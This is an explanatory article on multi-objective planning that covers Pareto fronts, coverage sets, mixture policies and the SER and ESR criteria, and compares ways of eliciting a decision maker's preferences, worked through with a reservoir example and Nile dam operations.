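# Asking a decision maker to choose among trade-off solutions in multi-objective planning

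## The problem: one plan must be picked from a set of trade-offs

Multi-objective planning, studied by researchers in both operations research and artificial intelligence, is the study of how to choose a course of action when several goals matter and more of one usually means less of another. For example, a dam operator wants to generate electricity, supply water to farms downstream in the dry season, and keep the lake low enough to catch a flood. Ordinary planning software maximises a single number, while multi-objective software keeps the goals separate. It therefore usually returns a set of plans, each of which would be best for someone with certain priorities.

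The decision maker, the person or body entitled to say which plan goes ahead, must then choose one. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to support that choice, uses the Nile as its example. Four reservoirs in Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia need a release decision every month for twenty years, and the goals include hydropower for Egypt and Ethiopia and small water deficits for Egypt and Sudan. With five objectives, the software can easily return hundreds of candidate plans, but only one can be carried out. Choosing well among them takes a method, and the methods rely on a few definitions.

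### Policies and value vectors

The standard model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state (how full the lake is, which month it is) and a controller takes an action (how far to open the gates). The action and chance together fix the next state, and a list of rewards arrives, one number per objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, write the model as

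$$\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle .$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the possible starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. The model differs from the single-objective one only in $\mathbf{R}$, which yields a vector of $d \ge 2$ numbers instead of a single number.

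A policy, written $\pi$, says what to do in each situation. A deterministic policy leaves nothing to chance, while a stochastic one sometimes does. A policy is stationary if it looks only at the current state and ignores the history. One run of a policy brings in a discounted total of the reward vectors, called the return:

$$\mathbf{G} = \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots$$

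The value vector of a policy lists its average return, objective by objective, with $\mathbb{E}$ standing for the average over everything that chance decides:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G} \mid \pi].$$

With a single objective, any two policies either tie or have a winner. Vectors have no such order, since one policy may do better on power and worse on irrigation. There is still one comparison that needs no opinion about priorities. A policy $\pi$ Pareto-dominates $\pi'$ when it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one:

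$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \forall i:\ V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \ \text{ and } \ \exists i:\ V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi'} .$$

The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates.

Suppose a planner has found five policies for a reservoir, and a water authority scores each from 0 to 10 on power and on irrigation, in that order: A (10, 1), B (8, 5), C (5, 6.5), D (2, 9) and E (4, 6). C gives more power than E (5 against 4) and more irrigation (6.5 against 6), so C dominates E, and nobody who values both has a reason to choose E. Among the other four, switching to a policy with a higher score on one objective means accepting a lower score on the other, so A, B, C and D form the Pareto front.

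### Utility functions, weights and coverage sets

The authority needs priorities to choose one of the four policies. Researchers represent these priorities by a utility function $u$, which turns a policy's value vector into one number that is higher the more the decision maker likes the policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) points out that this function may stay unwritten in the decision maker's mind, but picking a policy still amounts to applying it. Researchers usually assume at least that $u$ is monotonically increasing, meaning that more of any objective, with the rest unchanged, never makes things worse.

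The simplest utility function is linear, a weighted sum

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi},$$

with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Prices behave like this. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that yields several minerals: the value vector counts the kilos of each, the weights are the (rescaled) prices per kilo, and the weighted sum tracks the money earned. For the reservoir, let $w$ be the weight on power and $1-w$ the weight on irrigation.

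| Policy | Power | Irrigation | Weighted sum | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 + 9w | w is above 2/3 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 5 + 3w | w is between 0.4 and 2/3 |
| C | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 − 1.5w | never |
| D | 2 | 9 | 9 − 7w | w is below 0.4 |
| E | 4 | 6 | 6 − 2w | never |

The top-scoring plan changes where two plans tie: A and B both score 7 at $w = 2/3$, and B and D both score 6.2 at $w = 0.4$. C comes closest to winning at the second tie, where it scores 5.9. It beats B only when $w$ is below 1/3 and beats D only when $w$ is above 5/11, and no weight satisfies both conditions. So no weighted sum ranks C first, even though C is on the Pareto front.

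C can still be a sensible choice. If an authority's utility is power multiplied by the square of irrigation, C scores 5 × 6.5² = 211.25, ahead of B with 200, D with 162 and A with 10. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example about the mine. One site holds only the first mineral, another holds only the second, and a third holds some of both but less overall. An owner who has to keep two sorts of client partly satisfied may prefer the third site, even though it would not be the most valuable at any set of prices. Such an owner has a non-linear utility function, whether or not they know it.

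What the software ought to return therefore depends on which utility functions are possible. A coverage set holds at least one best policy for every one of them. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the class of possible utility functions and $\Pi$ the set of permitted policies, a coverage set $CS$ satisfies

$$\forall u \in \mathcal{U}\ \ \exists \pi \in CS\ \ \forall \pi' \in \Pi:\ \ u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \ge u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}).$$

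The formal definition also excludes policies that are not best for any utility function. When $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the linear functions, the result is a convex coverage set (CCS). For the reservoir, this set is A, B and D. When any monotonically increasing function is possible, C must be included again. Roijers and colleagues show that in this case the set generally can't be smaller than the front, except by leaving out duplicates with equal value vectors. They show this with the Tchebycheff function, which penalises the largest weighted shortfall from some ideal point. For every policy on the front, there are weights that make it the best under that function.

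In the example, the convex coverage set leaves out one of the four policies. In larger problems, it is usually far smaller than the front, which reduces both the computation and the number of policies a person has to look through.

### Mixing policies

There is a way to do better than C without finding any new policy. Let the authority toss a coin at the start of each season, running B on heads and D on tails. Over many seasons the average is

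$$\tfrac{1}{2}(8, 5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2, 9) = (5, 7).$$

This matches C on power and is half a point better on irrigation. The coin does not have to be fair, since any probability of B from 0.5 to 0.625 gives an average that dominates C.

A plan of this kind is a mixture policy, which picks one of several base policies at random at the start of each run and then sticks to it. Roijers and colleagues credit the general result to a 2009 paper led by their co-author Peter Vamplew. In MOMDPs with discounting and no final step, mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies can match or dominate any policy, including stochastic policies and policies with memory.

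The argument is short. Plot the value vectors in the convex coverage set and join neighbours with straight lines. Mixing two neighbours in the right proportion gives any point on the line between them. Could some other policy lie above the lines? If it did, it would be strictly best for some weights. But once the weights are fixed, the weighted rewards turn the problem into an ordinary single-objective one, and such a problem always has a best policy that is deterministic and stationary. That policy would then have to do at least as well, and the convex coverage set already matches every policy of its kind. So nothing lies above the lines. (The base policies do have to be neighbours. A fair coin between A and D averages (6, 5), which B alone beats.)

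*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that the achievable value vectors form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and that deterministic policies can reach its corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, when the objectives are long-run average costs per step, every point on the front is a weighted average of Pareto-optimal corners. A point on an edge between two adjacent corners needs a policy that randomises in only one state. But a non-linear utility function may have its best point in the middle of a face, and reaching it can take randomisation in as many states as there are objectives.

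All this greatly shrinks the planner's task, provided the decision maker will accept a coin toss, which is often doubtful. Roijers and colleagues think it may be inappropriate to settle a patient's treatment by chance, and Hayes and colleagues rule out a dam policy with any chance of emptying the reservoir onto the town below, however good its average. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, add accountability and interpretability to the reasons for insisting on deterministic policies. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the front can have dents, where a policy such as C is Pareto-optimal but lies below the line joining its neighbours.

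Alternating between plans on a fixed schedule can sometimes achieve the same result as choosing between them by coin toss. Roijers and colleagues give an example, adapted from a 1982 paper by White, with a single state and three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two actions dominates always taking the third, as long as $\gamma$ is above 0.5. An authority that refuses to choose by coin toss but would run B and D in alternate years could likewise average (5, 7) over the long run. The planner therefore can't determine whether C belongs in the set without information on which kinds of policy the decision maker will accept. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a full Pareto coverage set is necessary only when the utility function is unknown and may be non-linear, and policies must be deterministic.

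### Utility of the average, or average of the utility

Suppose, for simplicity, that B delivers exactly (8, 5) every season and D exactly (2, 9). The coin-toss plan then averages (5, 7), but no single season delivers that. Farmers and power stations get (8, 5) in some seasons and (2, 9) in others, and whether the average matters to them depends on how they get their utility.

Researchers distinguish two criteria. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), the average comes first and the utility function applies to it:

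$$U_{\text{SER}}(\pi) = u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G} \mid \pi]) = u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}).$$

Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), the utility function applies to the outcome of each single run, and the average comes afterwards:

$$U_{\text{ESR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G}) \mid \pi].$$

Suppose again that the authority multiplies power by the square of irrigation, and that one season counts as one run. Under SER, the coin toss is worth 5 × 7² = 245, well above C's 211.25. Under ESR, it is worth the average of 200 and 162, which is 181, well below C's value. SER therefore recommends the coin toss and ESR recommends C, even though the utility function and the coin are the same in both calculations.

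This cannot happen with linear utility, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. The weight ranges in the table hold under both criteria.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for choosing between SER and ESR. SER fits when the decision maker will run the policy many times and cares about the average result, and ESR fits when the result of a single run matters. In the paper's example, SER fits a commuter who has a monthly travel budget and needs to be on time at least three days in four, while ESR fits one who cannot be late on any day.

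*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which averages mislead. A patient wants a balance between effectiveness and comfort, so utility is the product of the two. A risky treatment gives either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal chances, and a steady one always gives (0.45, 0.45). The risky treatment has the better average, (0.5, 0.5), and therefore Pareto-dominates the steady one. But its expected utility is zero, because one factor is always zero, while the steady treatment's is 0.2025. Most patients go through a treatment only once, so they would not experience the average outcome. A planner that filtered by Pareto dominance on averages would discard the steady treatment before the patient saw it, even though it is the better choice.

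So under ESR the Pareto front can be the wrong set to show. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues still listed the definition of a coverage set for ESR as an open problem. Röpke and colleagues address it with the distributional undominated set. They compare whole distributions of outcomes and discard a policy only when another one dominates it in that stronger sense. The set contains the entire Pareto front and some other policies. In the reservoir example it keeps C even when coin tosses are allowed, because the coin toss has a 50% chance of giving a season with a power score of 2, and C never falls below 5. The set is guaranteed to contain a best policy only for decision makers who are risk-averse in a particular sense, for whom extra units of one objective are worth no more when the other is plentiful. The patient's product utility and the authority's both violate that condition, so the guarantee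 does not cover them, although the set happens to keep the right policy in both examples.

ESR is also harder to compute. Standard planning methods split a policy's value into the reward already received and the reward still to come, and a non-linear utility function does not split that way. SER has its own difficulty, which *AETDICE* (2026) illustrates with a two-step problem where utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two objectives. Unequal linear weights always pick the same one of two actions, whereas the SER-optimal policy chooses each with probability one half. To find those probabilities, the planner has to optimise over the whole policy at once, because they can't be found by rating the actions one at a time.

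What counts as one run is partly a matter of choice. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, returns of scalarised rewards, which applies the utility function at every time step and sums the results. Single-objective learning works this way by default. For the reservoir, the utility function might apply to each month, each season or a whole twenty-year licence. Over twenty years of coin tosses, B and D would come up about equally often, so an authority that judges the licence period as a whole would see something close to (5, 7) in a single run, and the difference between ESR and SER would mostly disappear. This averaging would not help a farmer whose orchard dies in one dry season.

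### Planning, selection and execution

Roijers and colleagues divide the process into three phases. In the planning phase (or learning phase, if the software has to discover by trial how the world responds), the computer produces a coverage set. In the selection phase, somebody picks one policy from that set, and in the execution phase, a controller carries out the policy.

Sometimes the best plan can be calculated. Roijers and colleagues imagine a transport system whose pollution costs depend on the market price of pollution credits. The planner prepares policies for every possible price, and once the price is known, an operator picks the policy with the highest weighted sum. In the reservoir example, a weight of 0.6 on power would give B. But suppose a new train line would spoil a beautiful view. The view has no market price, and a committee may not agree on one. The decision maker then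 has to compare the actual policies and judge which trade-off to accept.

Rulescu and colleagues argue that the design process should start with how execution will produce utility, from single runs or from averages, then move to what the person selecting a plan will need, and only then to what the planner should compute. Much of the field has instead started with what the planner computes. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, called the selection phase "under-studied" because research typically stopped once it had a coverage set, without addressing how to choose from it. Osika and colleagues found much the same in optimisation at large. Existing surveys mostly cover the algorithms, tools for exploring solutions have developed separately in different disciplines, and decision makers have no standard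 procedure to follow. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, describe earlier work in multi-objective reinforcement learning as mostly concerned with approximating the front, and note that decision makers typically see the resulting policies only as value vectors.

Part of the explanation is probably how researchers measure success. A common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of value vectors that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed poor point. A computer can calculate it without a decision maker, whereas testing a selection method requires people, or at least simulated ones, with preferences to discover. Hypervolume also doesn't measure the quality of the choice that follows. For example, if an authority's true weight on power is 0.6, B is worth 6.8 to it and D only 4.8. A planner that returns A, B, C and D has found the whole front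 of deterministic policies, so it achieves the highest hypervolume possible with such policies. If the authority then misreads the chart and chooses D, it loses 2 points of utility, a loss that researchers call regret. A planner that found only B would have scored worse on hypervolume but left the authority better off.

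## Deciding who states the preferences, and when

Before anyone picks an algorithm, the people running the project have to settle whose preferences count and when that person or body will state them. In the water example, somebody decided to show the authority a chart of policies, which it could misread. The authority could instead have told the planner at the start that power has a weight of 0.6, and the planner would have returned only B. It could also have answered a question or two while the planner was still searching.

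### Before, during or after the search

In the a priori approach, the decision maker supplies a utility function before planning starts, and the planner returns one policy that maximises it. In the a posteriori approach, the planner computes a coverage set without preference information, and the decision maker then picks a policy from it. In the interactive approach, the planner alternates between searching and querying the decision maker, using each answer to direct the next search.

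Ungredda and Branke (2023), in *When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, note that stating preferences early turns the task into an ordinary single-objective problem, but people find this very hard to do before they have seen the alternatives. Picking from a finished set is much easier, they write, but the set may take a lot of computation to produce, and with more than two objectives it grows so fast that people struggle to grasp its shape. Heidari, Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Data-Efficient Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization Using ParEGO*, also object to computing a whole set when the decision maker will use only one solution. Interactive methods avoid much of the work on policies nobody wants, but require more of the decision maker's attention.

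To illustrate the interactive route on the reservoir, suppose the planner has so far found only A and D, and the authority's utility is linear. The planner asks which is better, and the authority picks A. The two tie at $w = 0.5$, so the weight on power must be above 0.5. This rules out D and every weight below 0.5. The planner searches the remaining weights, finds B, and asks the authority to choose between A and B. Those tie at 2/3, so an authority with a weight of 0.6 picks B. Two answers are enough to identify B as the authority's choice, and the authority never has to state a weight.

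The shortcut depends on the utility being linear. An authority whose utility is power times the square of irrigation would choose D over A, then B over D. A planner that assumed a linear utility would then recommend B without looking for C, which this authority likes best.

*ParetoChat* (2026), a language-model interface for interactive optimisation, includes a simulated decision maker whose instructions describe a typical session. The decision maker first asks for solutions from across the range of trade-offs to learn how the objectives affect its preferences, then concentrates on the promising region.

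Only the a priori route requires someone to write down a utility function. *It's a matter of timescale* points out that someone must also choose a criterion for applying it, such as SER or ESR. A decision maker who picks a policy from a finished set doesn't have to do either.

### Six scenarios

Hayes and colleagues split the routes further, into six scenarios, three of which come from the earlier survey by Roijers and colleagues.

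| Scenario | What the person does | What the planner returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown utility function | Supplies the function after planning | A coverage set | A wind farm where nobody yet understands how operation affects maintenance costs |
| Decision support | Picks a policy without writing a function | A coverage set | A council choosing how to run a lake |
| Known utility function | States the function before planning | One policy | A traveller with a fixed budget, arrival time and means of transport |
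| Interactive decision support | Answers queries during planning or learning | One policy | A traveller who can put a figure on cost but not on comfort |
| Dynamic utility function | States new preferences when they change | A set of policies to switch among | Military purchasing under successive governments |
| Review and adjust | Picks a policy, reviews it, and may revise the choice or the objectives | A coverage set, and a new one if the objectives change | Traffic control that turns out to pollute the air around a school |

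Planning is the same in the first two scenarios, which differ only in the selection phase. The pollution credits and the spoiled view in the transport example illustrate this difference. Hayes and colleagues expect decision support to be the usual scenario when a person selects the solution, because people find it so hard to define their utility explicitly.

The problem can be hard even when the utility function is known, because standard planning methods do not work with non-linear functions.

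In the dynamic scenario, a finite number of policies can cover the infinitely many possible utility functions, a result that Hayes and colleagues credit to a 2005 paper by Natarajan and Tadepalli. For the reservoir, A, B and D cover every possible weight, so an authority whose priorities shift from one year to the next doesn't need to plan again. Switching policies may still have costs. A government that changes its mind about submarines has to cancel contracts and wind down factories, and a coverage set doesn't account for those costs unless someone has put them into the model.

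In the review-and-adjust scenario, the model can be wrong. Hayes and colleagues imagine a city that treats pollution as one objective until a map shows high levels around a school. The city then has to split the objective in two, one for the city as a whole and one for sensitive places. Such a split adds an objective, which can bring back policies the planner had discarded. For example, if the water authority adds flood safety as a third objective, and policy E scores 9 on it while C scores 4, C no longer dominates E.

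To work out which scenario applies, Hayes and colleagues recommend the utility-based approach. The project team collects whatever anyone already knows about the decision maker's utility and settles which kinds of policy are acceptable. The team uses those facts to decide which solution set the planner needs, then picks an algorithm that can find that set. If the set holds more than one policy, the team also designs a way for the decision maker to choose one. The older axiomatic approach assumes from the start that the answer is the Pareto front. In the reservoir example, the utility-based approach can leave fewer policies to choose from. If the authority sells both power and water at market prices, its utility is linear, which rules out C. If it also knows that a point of power will always be worth at least as much as a point of irrigation, the weight on power is at least 0.5, and only A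 and B remain.

### What goes wrong with an early reward function

Most reinforcement learning still assumes a single objective (Röpke, 2026), so somebody has to combine the objectives before learning starts. According to Hayes and colleagues, engineers usually do this by trial and error. For a dam, they might set a large penalty for floods, a reward for each unit of power and a smaller penalty for each step with too little irrigation. They then run the planner, look at the policy and adjust the numbers, repeating this until the behaviour is acceptable.

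Hayes and colleagues first object that this is a half-blind search. Suppose an engineer tries power weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 on the reservoir. The planner returns D, D, A and A, so the engineer may conclude that there are only two sensible ways to run the dam. Any weight between 0.4 and 2/3 would have returned B. An engineer who finds A acceptable and stops there would not know that B was available to the authority.

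The size of a change in a weight is also a poor guide to its effect. Doubling the weight on power from 0.35 to 0.7 raises the power score from D's 2 to A's 10, but raising the weight from 0.45 to 0.65 changes nothing. Some of the numbers a designer sets have no basis. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, ask whether a self-driving car should lose 10 points, 100 or a million for hitting a piece of street furniture. The designer has to pick one, and the choice may change how the car drives.

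An engineer who sets the penalty for a dry season is guessing both how much the government cares about farmers and how the penalty will change the policy. Hayes and colleagues think engineers should not be left with this responsibility, at least when the decision is important.

A single number also explains little about a decision afterwards. In one example, a household robot has smashed a vase. Asked why it did not swerve, the robot can report only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. A robot with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then consider what went wrong. The robot may have overestimated the risk to the dog, which is an error in prediction, or the estimate may have been right and the owner would gladly have accepted the risk, in which case the utility function was wrong.

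The remaining objections are that some preferences are non-linear, like those of the authority that likes C best, and that people change their minds. Laws also change, so Mannion and colleagues suggest storing a varied set of policies to let an operator switch to another without retraining the system from scratch.

Hayes and colleagues describe a real case, the control of a wet clutch (one whose plates run in oil). The controller moves a piston and should engage the clutch quickly and smoothly, with little loss of torque. Van Vaerenbergh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2012) learned a policy on an approximate simulation, as a step towards controlling the actual machine. Their reward was a single number that implicitly captured both aims, and the results were acceptable. Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (2013), in *On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods*, then compared the policies produced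 by several utility functions with varied parameters. According to Hayes and colleagues, some of those policies were better than those in the original study.

The comparison supports the complaint about blind tuning. A competent team stopped at a policy that worked, and a second team found better ones by searching systematically. (Van Vaerenbergh was an author of both papers, so the teams were not rivals.) But the second team also used scalar functions. It tried more of them, in a more orderly way. So the clutch example doesn't support the other objections, and in particular it doesn't show that a person choosing from a set would have chosen well.

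### Is one number enough?

Some researchers would say that handling multiple objectives does not require vector rewards. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward, which they define as a single number. They accept that there can be many goals, but hold that one signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also prefer general solutions to specialised ones, and regard multi-objective learning as a special case that would be solved by any solution to the general problem of maximising cumulative reward.

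Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reverse that last argument. A single reward is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors also handle single rewards, but not the reverse. They add that weighted sums cannot reach policies in the dents of the front, such as C. Some preferences, such as a lexicographic order in which irrigation matters only for breaking ties on power, cannot be represented by any single number. An agent that sees only the combined reward has no other policy ready when priorities change, whereas one that sees the parts can learn policies for other priorities while it pursues the current ones.

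At least for a planner with a short list, a suitable single number often exists despite these mathematical points. C becomes optimal if the controller gets a reward of 1 for every step on which it does what C would do. Ranking the four policies by power alone reproduces the lexicographic order, because no two of them tie on power (the difficulty arises when the objectives vary continuously). But an engineer can write the reward that produces C only after somebody has found C and chosen it.

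Vamplew and colleagues similarly point out that one can describe a squirrel as maximising a reward for survival and still have no idea how to build a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. For a planner, then, the dispute is mostly about whether anyone knows the right number to maximise before seeing the policies. The scalar side is right about a stock-trading system, where profit in dollars will do, but it is hard to believe that anyone knows the right number for the Nile dams in advance.

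Their other practical argument is about responsibility. The engineers of a self-driving car are probably neither ethicists nor lawyers. The utility of the car's deployment is not theirs, and they may not be responsible for its accidents. The people who are responsible need to see the available trade-offs, but a reward function that combines all the objectives at the start hides those trade-offs. Keeping the objectives separate also makes mistakes easier to fix later. If an outcome shows that the overseers chose the wrong trade-off, they can select another policy without retraining. A wrong estimate on one objective requires more training, and only a missing objective requires a new model.

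Several people who wrote this reply also co-wrote the practical guide with Hayes, so the two lists of objections are not independent.

### Do the preferences exist yet?

A decision maker may not have preferences to state before the search. Osika and colleagues cite research on preference construction by Warren and co-authors (2011), which suggests that preferences depend on context and that people often work them out only when they have a choice to make. Osika and colleagues give this as a reason why elicitation typically happens during or after the search. If preferences do form this way, an authority that names a weight of 0.6 in January is guessing at an opinion it will form when it sees the plans in June.

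The simulated decision maker in *ParetoChat* has fixed preferences that are not available to it at first. It can call a tool that returns a preference score for any solution, and exploring reveals its preferences without changing them. Most experiments on elicitation need a fixed preference function like this to compute regret.

In *Interactive Preferences and Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Williams, Bailey and colleagues built software to help university students plan their courses. They assumed that some students do not know their preferences, and that students' preferences may contradict each other or change. A student starts from a ready-made profile, such as wanting to go to graduate school or wanting "to party like a rock star", and adjusts it on a scale from "must not have" to "must have". The planner produces a plan, and the student walks through it and can then revise the preferences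 and ask for another.

In their example, a computer science student named Petra rates a course on artificial intelligence highly and one on programming languages very low, because she has heard that she would have to speak in every programming languages class. The resulting plan includes the AI course. As she and her adviser step through the plan, they see that her chance of a good grade in AI is low, since she got Cs in logic and discrete mathematics, and that her chance in programming languages is much better. She decides that speaking in class is not so bad, changes both ratings, and gets a plan that includes programming languages.

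Someone who sees the options first may learn from them, but can also work backwards from the option they like to a principle that favours it. If the chair of the water authority has promised the power company a good year, he or she can easily look at a chart with A at one end and decide that irrigation matters little. A body that has published its principles beforehand can't do this unnoticed, which is one reason for public buyers to announce their criteria before opening bids.

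Petra's case shows how hard it is to tell learning from rationalisation. What she learned about her chances in the AI course gave her a good reason to rate it lower, but her view of speaking in class also changed, even though she had learned nothing new about it. Maybe she had exaggerated a small dislike, or maybe she was reconciling herself to the course she now had to take. Petra is an illustration, not an experimental subject, and Williams and colleagues only conjecture that the back-and-forth leads to better plans and happier users.

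Their software helps with both worries by keeping every plan in its own tab, together with the preferences that produced it. The authority could work the same way. Before seeing any policy, it would write down the few things it is sure of, for instance that irrigation must never score below 5, which rules out A. It would leave the weights open until it has seen B, C and D. It could relax the limit later, but only on the record and with a stated reason.

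### Asking once, before the search ends

Ungredda, Branke and co-authors measured how much it matters when the decision maker states preferences, on problems where evaluating each candidate takes a computationally demanding simulation. A limit of 100 evaluations leaves gaps in the front, and the decision maker's favourite probably lies in one of them. To address this, they use Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model fitted to the candidates evaluated so far predicts the results for all the others.

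Partway through the budget, the program uses the model to predict a front with many points, and the decision maker picks one. The point may not be achievable, but the choice indicates what the decision maker prefers. The program spends the rest of the budget looking for a solution that the decision maker would consider at least as good.

In *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Ungredda, Branke and colleagues (2021) tested when to ask the decision maker to choose, using three two-objective test functions. Asking with one evaluation left gave better final choices than asking after the last one. With a budget of 100 evaluations, the best time to ask was after about 80. With a budget of 40, it was right at the end, because the predicted front was too rough to be worth asking about any earlier.

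A second version, *Single Interaction Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022), keeps every utility function consistent with the decision maker's pick, averages over them, and returns a single recommendation at the end. The team tested it on four problems with two or three objectives, including rocket injector design, and repeated each run 20 times with a new simulated decision maker. With a budget of 100 evaluations, asking at any point within a broad range during the run gave significantly lower regret than asking after it ended. On the HOLE problem, asking after 80 of 100 evaluations did almost as well as asking at the end of 200.

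Asking early on HOLE was substantially worse than waiting. To find out why, the team ran an idealised version in which the question revealed the true utility function exactly, and there asking at the earliest moment worked best. So the harm comes from choosing based on inaccurate information about the options, not from stating preferences early. A budget of 20 was too small for asking early to help much, and at 200 only some problems still showed a small benefit.

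The results also depend on the program's assumptions about utility. When the simulated decision makers had linear utility and the program assumed the Tchebycheff function, regret rose substantially, and on two of the four problems asking earlier was never significantly better than asking at the end. A program that allowed for both kinds of function benefited from early asking on all four problems, but less than one that assumed the right kind from the start.

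### Letting the algorithm decide when to ask

Ungredda and Branke went on to let the program choose, at every step, between evaluating another candidate and asking the decision maker to compare two. Let $G^*$ be the expected utility of the solution that the program would currently recommend. It estimates, for each possible action,

$$\text{value of the action} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G^*_{\text{after}}] - G^*_{\text{now}}}{\text{cost of the action}}$$

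and takes the action with the highest value.

In the reservoir example, suppose the authority's utility is linear and the planner considers every weight from 0 to 1 equally likely. Without a query, the planner would recommend B, with an expected utility of 6.5. Now suppose it first asks the authority to choose between A and D. If the authority chooses A, the weight is above 0.5 and averages 0.75, so the planner recommends A, which gives an expected utility of 7.75. If the authority chooses D, the weight averages 0.25 and the planner recommends D, which gives 7.25. The two answers are equally likely, so the query raises expected utility by one point, to 7.5. Knowing the weight exactly would raise it only to about 7.63, so further queries can add at most 0.13 on average. The planner should go back to looking for new policies if it expects the search to add more than that.

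Ungredda and Branke compared their program with three fixed schedules. In the first, the decision maker was asked about random pairs at regular intervals. In the second, the queries were also about random pairs but came after all the evaluations, as on the a posteriori route. In the third, the queries came at regular intervals, but each was about the most valuable pair. The test problems had two objectives and came in three versions, from a narrow front to a wide one. Each run allowed a combined total of 30 evaluations and queries, and the results are averages over 200 runs.

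On the narrowest front, about four queries were enough for the best result, and wider fronts needed more. This makes sense because candidates on a narrow front are so alike that a mistake about preferences does little harm. The program chose a sensible number of queries by itself and did as well as or better than the fixed schedules at their best settings. A possible exception is the widest front, where the schedule with well-chosen pairs might have improved with even more queries.

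With random pairs, spreading the queries through the search was only slightly better than saving them for the end. Choosing the pairs well made a much larger difference. On this evidence, a team with limited effort should prioritize choosing good questions over deciding when to ask them.

All these decision makers were simulated with fixed utility functions, and unlike real people, they never gave a wrong answer. An afternoon of a minister's time is also not equivalent to one run of a simulation. The formula can weight the two differently, but the experiments did not vary the weights. The results are therefore best read as showing how preference information interacts with an unfinished search. They are not evidence about whether people form their preferences as they look at solutions.

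### Choosing a route

These considerations can conflict. On the Nile, five objectives and hundreds of policies are too much for anyone to take in, which favours queries during the search. But several governments have to answer for the result, and each will want to see what it is giving up, which favours a finished set. Planners can often combine the approaches by setting firm limits before planning, computing a coverage set within those limits, and then using queries to narrow it down. Where the conflict remains, accountability should probably take priority, because saving computation does not justify letting an engineer decide how much water Sudan gets.

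| Consideration | State the utility function before planning | Answer queries during planning | Choose from a finished set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing the set | High | High, but a rough early front is affordable | Low, or worth paying because the set will serve many decisions |
| Number of objectives | Any, if the function is certain | More than two or three | Two or three, which fit on a chart |
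| How well the decision maker knows the preferences | Exactly, as with market prices | Well enough to compare two policies | Hardly at all before seeing the options |
| How often the preferences change | Rarely | Rarely once planning is over | Often, so that switching policies beats planning again |
| Who is accountable | The person who writes the function, or a body that must publish its criteria first | One person or a small group with time to answer | A council or several parties who must see and defend the trade-off |

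## Letting the decision maker browse and steer the set

A short list is enough for someone choosing among the four reservoir policies. On the Nile, with hundreds of policies, people need a readable picture of the set and a way to tell the software which part to show next. Cibulski (2024), in *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice*, also holds that people form their preferences while they choose. If they do, whatever a display makes easy to see will affect what the decision maker ends up wanting.

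### Charts, and how many objectives they can hold

A scatter plot shows each policy as a dot and each objective as an axis. With power along the bottom, the reservoir's front runs from D at the top left to A at the bottom right, and E is visibly below and to the left of C. Three axes are about the limit. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) notes that squeezing more objectives into two or three dimensions loses information about which solutions dominate which. One alternative is a separate plot for every pair of objectives, but $m$ objectives need $m(m-1)/2$ plots, which is ten for the Nile's five objectives and 28 for eight. Each plot also relates only two objectives, as *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates* (2017) points out. A policy that looks dominated on one plot may be on the front because of an objective that the plot leaves out.

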